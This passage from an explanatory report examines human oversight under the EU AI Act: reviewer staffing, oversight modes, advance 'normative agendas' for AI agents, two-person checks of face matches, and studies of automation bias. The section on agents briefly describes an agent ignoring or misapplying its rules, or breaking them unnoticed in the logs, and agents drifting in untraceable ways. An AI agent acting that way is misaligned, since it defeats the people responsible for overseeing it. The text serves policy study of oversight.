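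The account by Sterz and colleagues helps show when such blame is unfair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter who had one minute per application and no permission to change the ranking does not meet these conditions, whatever they signed. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from theirs. An overseer without real control may not feel responsible either. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

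The Act's fines fall on the deployer, but the employer can still discipline the recruiter. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the root causes of a failure. If a controller misses a critical warning, for example, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than the controller could handle.

Sterz and colleagues think it would be premature for the law to drop the oversight duty. They describe the research on oversight as mixed, with people catching a system's errors in some cases, and argue that nobody can sensibly dismiss oversight before defining what would make it effective.

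Without Article 26(2), an employer could still assign a recruiter to oversee the tool and blame them when it went wrong, but the Act would no longer require the employer to give that recruiter any training, authority or support. The danger of scapegoating is therefore a reason to keep the duty and enforce it strictly. Strict enforcement will not fix a bad product, however. According to the EDPS checklist, an organisation should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

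### How many people the work takes

Whether an overseer has enough time depends largely on how many recommendations need review and how long each review takes. If a tool makes 400 recommendations a day and a proper review of each takes 3 minutes, the reviews take 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. At 7.5 working hours a day, that requires about 2.7 full-time people, before allowing for breaks, meetings and holidays.

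If the employer assigns one person, that person has 450 minutes a day for 400 recommendations, or about 68 seconds for each. If that person takes the full 3 minutes for each, they can review only 150 a day, and 250 go unreviewed.

What happens to those 250 recommendations depends on how the employer has set up the process. Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* between a human who acts as a "gate", who must approve an output before it takes effect, and one who acts as a "switch", who can step in but whose silence lets the output through. With a switch, 250 recommendations a day take effect without anyone having looked at them. A gate instead creates a backlog that grows by 250 a day and reaches 1,250 after a working week, which makes the staff shortage visible but will soon put pressure on the recruiter to hurry.

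The average of 3 minutes is also sensitive to difficult cases. If 40 of the 400 recommendations need 15 minutes each, the total rises to 28 hours, or about 3.7 people. The time needed varies with the task too. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. An employer should therefore time some careful reviews before it decides on staffing. If it simply divides the available hours by the number of cases, the result will fit its budget whether or not it allows enough time for a good review.

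The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. If breaks and other interruptions leave 6 hours for reviewing, and each recommendation takes 3 minutes, the quota would be 120 recommendations per person, and the employer would need four people on duty to cover all 400.

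An employer that cannot pay for this has to do fewer reviews or use the tool less. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could preselect the outputs a person should check, for instance by setting aside applications that the tool has obviously assessed fairly. A recruiter with time for 150 full reviews could then check 110 flagged applications and 40 chosen at random from the rest. Without the random checks, nobody would find out if the preselection software had wrongly set applications aside.

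### Retrospective, alert-triggered and continuous oversight

Time pressure also depends on when the overseer gets involved. DIN's contents list for the draft standard prEN 18229-3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

In retrospective review, the overseer looks at results after the event, as the retail chain's data analyst does when comparing selection rates. By then, the harm may already have happened. The EDPS adds that an analyst who looks only at a sample may miss errors in the other cases, so it recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

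With alert-triggered intervention, the system runs until it issues a warning and the overseer steps in, for example because a CV is in a language the tool handles badly. This saves a lot of time but depends on the system issuing a warning when one is needed. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that systems will hand over unusual cases, because many cannot reliably detect when they have reached their limits. People also perform poorly when they must suddenly take over in an emergency.

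Continuous monitoring means someone watches the system while it works and can step in at once. It suits processes in which harm develops quickly, but people find it hard to stay attentive when almost nothing goes wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to detect or prevent such distraction.

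Most employers will need a combination. The retail chain could add alerts for unusual applications to the recruiter's checks and the analyst's comparisons.

The draft standard has a separate clause headed "Reaction timeframe", under which the overseer must be able to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. If the recruitment tool sends rejection e-mails the moment it finishes a ranking, no recruiter can react in time. If the employer holds the e-mails until the next morning, the recruiter has several hours. Employers can often add a delay this easily, because many automated decisions take effect immediately only by default.

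Other systems have to act before a person could intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The draft standard covers such cases under the heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". This clause and the one on reaction time are both in the part on risk management, which suggests providers will have to examine the problem for each risk before they choose an oversight measure.

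The Act has no exemption for fast systems, but Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Recital 73 adds that these measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override. Spain's AESIA accepts that human intervention in every decision is often impossible or undesirable, but argues that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more verification and governance a system needs. A provider that claims people are too slow to oversee its system should therefore expect to do more testing beforehand.

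### AI agents and oversight planned in advance

The problem of speed is greatest with AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The Act does not define agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they meet its definition of an AI system, and classes recruitment agents as high-risk. Such an agent might screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection e-mails.

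If an agent takes five actions for each of 400 applications a day, reviewing all 2,000 actions would take more than 33 hours even at one minute each, which is the daily work of about 4.4 full-time people. The employer would have little reason to use an agent.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that this is a structural limit that extra staff cannot remove. If people approve each action, the agent loses the autonomy that made it useful. If they look only at overall patterns, they may recognise too late that individually harmless actions can add up to serious harm. In the paper's example, an agent manages a research leader's e-mail and handles dozens of items an hour. Each polite refusal may look fine, but together they damage the group's relations with its collaborators.

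Baum and colleagues propose doing more of the oversight in advance. Before the agent starts, the responsible person writes a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter over. The agent then acts within the agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda for the next round. While the agent works, people intervene mainly when one of the handover conditions arises.

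The agenda for a recruitment agent might allow it to schedule interviews but forbid it to reject anyone without a recruiter's approval. It might also require the agent to pause if the selection rates of men and women differ by more than a set amount. The recruiter would need several days before each hiring round to write and test these rules, and time afterwards to read the logs. They would also need authority over the agent's settings, which the IT department controls in many companies.

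Baum and Laux count writing rules in advance as a form of human involvement in a running system only if the rules concern a specific use and people can revise them in light of what the system does. A rule that nobody can revise during the system's life is part of its design. In their braking example, a person who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity within legal limits has control over the running system, even though they cannot intervene during an emergency.

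Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways an agenda can fail, which are failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The recruiter might forget to write a rule about career breaks, or the agent might misapply the rule, ignore it, or break it in a way that the recruiter misses in the logs. Distinguishing these failures helps to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for the results regardless of fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. That seems fair only if this person actually controlled the agenda. A recruiter who merely signed rules written by the vendor would again be the liability sponge.

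Baum and colleagues argue that oversight of this kind is compatible with Article 14. Their proposal is philosophical, however, and does not show that people can write agendas good enough to prevent harm. They also discuss the danger that an agenda gives its writer an illusion of control. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

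An employer that relies on rules set in advance should therefore keep a working stop function and people with the time to use it. It also needs an agent whose behaviour stays traceable, because a recruiter must know how the agent has changed to revise the rules sensibly. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, however many overseers the employer assigns.

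## Two-person verification of biometric identifications

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, as in the stadium example. Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. It is also the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires the people who check an output to have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

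### What Article 14(5) requires

The rule applies to any "action or decision" that the deployer bases on an identification. A stadium operator may not ban a visitor when only one employee has confirmed the software's match, and arguably may not even send a steward to ask for the visitor's name. The rule covers only positive identifications, so it doesn't require anyone to check for offenders the software missed.

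The text published by the European Commission requires the provider's oversight measures to "ensure" that no one acts on an identification until two people have confirmed it. A provider could meet this requirement by having the software withhold the name until two people have logged in separately and confirmed the match.

The Act does not define "separately verified". At a minimum, each person has to compare the images and reach a conclusion, so a supervisor who countersigns without looking does not count. It is less clear whether the second person may know the first person's answer. A provider could argue that two people who check the same screen one after the other have verified the match separately. The stricter reading, under which neither knows the other's answer, fits the purpose of the rule better, because a second check adds little if it tends to repeat the first.

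Under Recital 73, the two people may work for the same organisation or for different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic log entries can be a sufficient record of the two checks.

The European Commission's *Article 12* makes some of that logging compulsory. The system must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The list does not include what each reviewer could see or how long they looked. Unless the provider logs more than this minimum, an inspector could establish that two people confirmed a match but not that they did so separately.

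Counting the operator as one of the two verifiers is more questionable when the software returns a list of candidates. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used by the Italian police. It compares a photograph with more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates ranked by similarity, without declaring any of them a match. An operator who picks one of the 50 has made the identification, so if the operator counts as one of the two, only one other person checks it. The recital's wording seems to allow this.

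### The exception for police, migration, border control and asylum

The exception for these fields applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate. Without such a law, a police chief who is short of staff cannot invoke it. The Act contains no test for what is disproportionate.

A second reviewer would be hard to provide, for example, at a small border post at night or during an urgent search for an abducted child. But a wrong match in policing or migration control can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, which is usually worse than being turned away from a football match. A legislator could reduce this harm by waiving the second check only in emergencies and requiring it as soon as possible afterwards.

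Where a country uses the exception, Article 26(2) still requires a competent overseer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*, searches of recorded footage should still be strictly necessary and targeted, and should use a closed set of legally acquired video. These limits reduce the number of searches, but they do not help anyone notice when a match is wrong.

### How accurately people compare faces

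Most people recognise their friends easily, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can compare the faces of strangers. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), error rates of 10% to 20% are common in ideal conditions, even among professionals. Poor or old images, faces of another race and time pressure make people even less accurate.

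Much of the evidence on professionals is older and comes from the Australian Passport Office. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, sent students to the desks of 30 officers in Sydney. The officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student in front of them. They wrongly accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid ones. The task was easier than real passport work because the photos were only a few days old and the researchers chose each "impostor" from a small, varied group of students, whereas real fraudsters can look for someone who resembles them.

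Face recognition software automatically finds lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a passport photo and the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the trials, one of the eight was an older photo of the same person. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the match or say there wasn't one.

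Passport officers who used this kind of software in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners did better, at 69.1%. True matches are usually much rarer in real work than the one in two in this experiment, and White and colleagues suspect that this rarity makes people worse at finding them.

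Their explanation for the low scores is that the larger the database, the more closely the wrong candidates resemble the person. Verification under Article 14(5) would therefore be unusually difficult at the stadium, where reviewers would see only faces that the software had already found similar.

### Experience, short courses and natural ability

Years of service did not predict accuracy in either Australian study. The officers in the 2014 experiments averaged more than eight years in the job, and some had served for over twenty, but the veterans did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, which makes it hard to improve with practice.

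Short courses do not help much. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four courses that government agencies were using. Two one-hour online courses and a half-day course for 204 staff of an Australian agency produced no improvement, although 93% of the agency staff believed they had got better. People who wrongly believe they have improved may be less inclined to doubt a match.

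After a three-day course in the United Kingdom, 32 police officers and civilian staff improved on a standard test with good photographs. They did not improve on images like those in their casework, which included stills from security cameras. They scored 72% on those images after the course, compared with 71% for students who had not taken it. A course certificate therefore gives a stadium operator weak evidence that a reviewer can do the job.

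Natural ability is a better guide. In the 2014 experiments, some officers made no mistakes on a test while others scored below 70%, and passport staff in the 2015 study scored from 20% to 85%. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of specialist. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) explains that "examiners" write forensic reports for courts, "reviewers" make quicker decisions on matters such as visas, and "super-recognisers" have an unusual natural talent for recognising faces. All three groups were more accurate than fingerprint examiners and students, but individual scores varied widely.

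In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the passport-list task, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be chance. Natural talent seems able to match specialist training and practice, though with so few people this is only a rough indication.

How much an employer gains by selecting for talent is less clear. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students standard face tests and a simulation of the passport task, then a second simulation a week later with new images. Choosing the best performers on the tests brought "surprisingly modest" gains. Scores on the second simulation correlated at 0.46 with a standard face-matching test and at 0.60 with the first simulation. The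 stadium operator would therefore do better to test candidates on images like its own footage than on clean portraits.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Even a well-chosen reviewer will confirm some false matches, so the value of the rule depends on whether the other reviewer catches them. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people recruited online wrongly accepted about 21% of pairs that showed two different people. If each stadium reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2).

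Errors are rarely independent. If *p* is each reviewer's error rate and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's mistake gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the two reviewers let through 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%, of false matches. This is three times the 4% they would let through if the correlation were 0.

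A correlation this high can arise even if neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose that, of 300 false matches, 100 are striking lookalikes and 200 fool nobody. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 60 of the lookalikes, each has an error rate of 20% overall but 60% on lookalikes. Both reviewers would then confirm about 36 of the same lookalikes, or 12% of all 300 false matches.

Carragher and Hancock found that two people's answers to the same pairs correlated at about 0.54. This figure should not be used as *ρ* because it describes answers rather than errors, and two people who were always right would agree perfectly. A more useful finding is that averaging the answers of two different people improved accuracy more than averaging two answers from the same person. This suggests that different people make partly different mistakes, which the two-person rule depends on.

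Letting the second reviewer see the first answer reduces this advantage. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge pairs of faces. Some saw a label saying that a human or a computer had already judged the pair to be the "same person" or "different people". The labels shifted their judgements by a full step on a seven-point scale, whether the volunteers believed the labels came from a human or a computer. Volunteers could still tell faces apart as well as before, but after reading "same person" they needed less similarity to call a pair a match.

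Suppose the first reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. The second reviewer sees the first's decisions and wrongly confirms 60% of the false matches that the first confirmed and 10% of those that the first rejected. The second reviewer's overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, the same as without any influence. But both reviewers are wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of false matches, which again corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. An employer that monitors only each reviewer's accuracy would not notice the problem. If some of the false matches were also difficult lookalikes, the correlation would probably be higher.

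Choosing reviewers who are good at recognising faces may not stop the first reviewer's answer from influencing the second. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short security-style videos and, for some videos, told them what a supposed super-recogniser had decided. These statements influenced participants' decisions, and better face memory did not protect against this. The study used a memory task and only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser, so it provides little evidence about the most skilled people. Hiding the first answer is still safer than trusting a skilled colleague to ignore it.

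Tiredness or routine could also bias both reviewers in the same direction. Carragher and Hancock had participants judge the same 80 pairs three times in one session, which took about 23 minutes on average. Participants became more inclined to answer "same", and wrongly accepted 30% of the different-person pairs in the last round, up from 21% in the first. Even if two reviewers' errors were independent, this increase would roughly double the rate at which both accept a false match, from 4.5% to 9%. Familiarity with the repeated pairs may explain part of the change. The aim of avoiding delay in *Recital 73* also carries a risk, since *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) links hurry to greater reliance on the software.

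### The cost in true matches

Requiring two confirmations also makes it easier for a real offender to escape identification. In the first round of Carragher and Hancock's experiment, people correctly accepted 85% of pairs that showed the same person. If two independent reviewers with that accuracy must both accept a match, they will confirm only about 72% of true matches (0.85 × 0.85).

The table applies these rates to a stadium system that flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 are on the list. Each reviewer confirms 85% of true matches and 20% of false ones. The row with correlated errors assumes the same correlation for true and false matches.

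| Review procedure | True matches confirmed (of 100) | False matches confirmed (of 900) | Share of confirmed matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85 | 180 | 32% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| Two reviewers, error correlation 0.5 | 79 | 108 | 42% |
| Any two of three reviewers, independent errors | 94 | 94 | 50% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, adding the second reviewer spares 144 innocent people and lets 13 more offenders go. That trade-off seems good at a football match but could look worse in a search for someone planning an attack. Even with two reviewers, a third of the people the stadium acts against are innocent, because the software flagged many more innocent people than offenders.

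The last row matters because Article 14(5) does not address disagreement between reviewers. As worded, it could allow a stadium operator to send every disputed match to a third person and act if that person confirms it. This would recover most of the lost true matches, but it would also let through more than twice as many false ones as a strict two-person check. An operator should decide how to treat disagreements before it starts using the system, rather than look for another reviewer only when it dislikes the answer.

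### What the draft standards plan

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a separate clause, 5.8, for remote biometric identification. In the contents list published by DIN, the clause's first heading is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software should block a match until the reviewers have finished. Other headings cover the review process and interface, mechanisms for the independence of manual reviewers, documentation, and competency requirements for those reviewers.

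Independence has its own provisions, but it is unclear from the headings whether reviewers must work without seeing each other's answers. The competency requirements begin on the same page as the documentation requirements and the next chapter, so they can hardly be long enough for a detailed syllabus or test. A short requirement could still be useful if reviewers had to show measured accuracy on realistic images rather than years of service or course attendance.

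The interface provisions could matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Naser and colleagues tested 180 untrained people on a copy of the Italian police system. When the list did not contain the person they were looking for, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several candidates together than if they saw them one at a time or in fours.

An early draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 9868 was more explicit. *9868 standard development at SC37* (2022), a presentation on the draft, describes a "double blind review" of the candidates a system proposes, along with a log of all decisions. The draft also recommended operator training and "certification and validation of competence". The value of such a certificate would depend on whether holders had to show they could compare faces accurately or only had to complete a course like those Towler and colleagues tested.

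## What studies find about how well people oversee AI

Article 14 rests on the idea that a competent person watching a high-risk system can tell when it is wrong and will then correct it. Researchers have tested this idea in many fields, including aviation and medicine. The results are discouraging enough that one widely cited review recommends that lawmakers stop relying on human oversight.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

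In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by a computer alone, fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Under the seven strictest documents, which include the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, overseers should be able to disagree with an algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Article 14(4) sets much the same requirements.

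Green argues that people cannot do these oversight tasks reliably. In the studies Green reviews, people often override an algorithm when it is right and accept its advice when it is wrong. Explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the output. These findings are about older systems, and some date from the 1990s.

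If people cannot oversee algorithms, a rule that requires oversight can make a bad tool look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but relied on judges to use their discretion. Green argues that a court that distrusts a score should demand a better one or ban it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI in general and compares vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, but adds no new data.

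This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to the Wisconsin ruling, because the Act also requires providers to meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, however closely someone watches the system. Green's critique covers only people who judge individual outputs as they appear, so it hardly applies to an analyst who compares selection rates after each hiring round. But Green's alternative would go further than the Act by requiring a public agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before using the algorithm.

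### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites, run in 2023, is the closest to the recruitment example. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan. They used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs of these people.

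About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

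This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The discriminatory AI made them less likely to choose Italians. Accounts of its effect on gender bias differ. The conference paper reports that a bias against men turned into a bias against women. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), also describes the overall effect as a smaller bias against men, and finds the reversal among male participants. The fair AI reduced the gender bias but left German participants' bias against Italians in place.

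The AI did not help the HR professionals choose better performers either. Those without AI picked people who solved 59 sums on average, about the same as if they had chosen at random. With either AI, the average was 60. If they had always followed the discriminatory AI, the average would have been 65, although that figure is probably too high because the researchers had trained the AI on the same applicants.

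The overseers in this experiment often overrode the AI tool, partly to suit their own preferences, and this did not prevent discrimination. An employer who looks for a recruiter with a healthy distrust of AI may therefore get someone who replaces the tool's bias with their own. But the experiment was artificial. Participants knew only six facts about each applicant, never learned how their choices turned out, and were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair. A recruiter with a full application and a legal duty not to discriminate may do better.

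### Decision quality with and without AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that compared people, AI and the two together. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does the same for newer studies of generative AI. Both measure effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. If *g* is 0.64, a typical person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it, assuming normally distributed scores.

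| | 2024 review (older systems) | 2026 update (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. For decision tasks in the 2024 review, this second difference was *g* = −0.27. Across all tasks in that review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of cases.

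The losses came from cases in which the AI was better at the task than the people. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73% by itself, so their changes made its answers worse. With the same setup and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

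*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. That suggested the problem might be fading, but this now looks premature because the update found a loss again with generative AI. However, only 171 of the update's effect sizes bear on this comparison, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with Vaccaro and colleagues checking samples of 30 papers at each stage.

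Both reviews report averages that count every decision equally, so they don't quite measure what Article 14 is for. An overseer's main job is to prevent serious harm. A doctor who wrongly changes ten harmless recommendations but stops one fatal dose has done that job well, even though the average falls.

### How far expertise protects against wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

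When the tool's suggestion was wrong, the share of images that radiologists classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. This earlier study used a simulated tool, whose 30% error rate would be high for a product on the market.

Inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as experienced ones when the AI's suggestions were correct. The difference between them appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that watched its radiologists work with a mostly accurate AI would therefore have had little chance of telling which of them could catch its mistakes.

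*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a more recent simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also found less automation bias among more senior trainees. Their odds of automation bias were about a tenth of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09), but with only 20 trainees in the study, the true effect could be much smaller.

Experts can still make poor use of correct advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an earlier radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve average performance, because radiologists gave them too little weight.

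### Whether training helps

Article 26(2) lists training alongside competence and authority, so it matters whether training makes people better overseers. The most relevant trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which few employers are likely to give a recruiter. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

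Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One group saw error-free recommendations, while the other saw ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors who did not know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the loss on those three was probably larger than the average loss. If both groups did equally well on the other three, it was about 28 points after adjustment.

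The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap that the paper attributes to automation bias may exist only because one group missed out on good advice. If these doctors would have scored 75% on their own, the flawed advice hardly lowered their scores and the good advice raised them by ten points. Automation bias probably explains part of the gap, but the trial cannot show how much.

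Other evidence on training is more limited. According to Green, older research found that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. They took the test just before the task, so the result does not show whether an employer's annual course would have a lasting effect.

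*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked on a case with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose once they had the chatbot. All of them had heard the lecture, so the improvement shows the value of the chatbot, not the lecture.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work which suggests that doctors benefit more from language models after AI-literacy training. This is weak evidence about oversight, because a course that teaches people to get more out of a tool may also lead them to follow it more often, which helps when the tool is right and harms when it is wrong.

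Practice with a bad tool may not teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to do this, even though they received an explanation of the algorithm and worked with it over several rounds.

On this evidence, years of professional training protect against wrong advice better than any AI course researchers have tested. The face comparison courses discussed earlier also did little. An employer should therefore look for a recruiter who already judges applications well and teach them to use the tool, rather than expect a course to turn a weak judge of applications into a good overseer.

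To settle the question, a trial would need to assign staff at random to a course or to no course, then measure how they respond to both right and wrong advice. None of the studies above did this. A large employer could run a version of this trial at little cost, because it can rarely train everyone at once. It could draw lots to decide which half of its recruiters take the course in January and which half in March, then test both groups in February, when only the first has been trained.

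### Explanations, confidence signals and independent judgement

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, although providers often hope that explanations will help people spot errors. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy.

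The 2026 update is more favourable, reporting that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. These results are compatible if explanations mainly make people more willing to follow advice. That helps on average, because the advice is usually right, but it gives no protection when the advice is wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors raised their accuracy on medical questions from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. When the advice came with a source that supported it, the doctors were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% instead of 34%) but less likely to resist incorrect advice (35% instead of 92%).

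Suppose a doctor and the model disagree 100 times, and the model is right in 80 of those cases and the doctor in the other 20. Without supporting sources, the doctor's final answer is right about 46 times, and the doctor accepts about 2 of the model's 20 wrong answers. With sources, the final answer is right about 69 times, but the doctor accepts 13 of the wrong answers. The sources make the doctor more accurate overall but worse at overseeing the model, because the doctor rejects fewer of its errors.

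The size of that effect is uncertain because the doctors themselves rated whether a source supported the answer. Doctors who already believed the answer may have been more likely to say that the source supported it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested confidence displays more carefully in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Some doctors first saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical questions, then saw a colour-coded confidence signal beside each recommendation. According to the trial's listing on Syfrah, half the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This mix matters because a red warning that made doctors reject good and bad advice alike would be no improvement. All the doctors had AI training, as in the 2025 trial, so neither trial tests the effect of training.

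Having people reach their own view first looks more promising. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites earlier experiments in which prompting people to make a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion improved results. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one when the AI was wrong, but some were susceptible to doing so, particularly when its output came early.

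People seem able to form their own judgement first and still benefit from AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. In neither order did doctors with AI reliably outperform the AI alone. An employer can therefore ask recruiters to note their own assessment before they see the AI's score, though this takes some extra time per application.

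### Loss of skill

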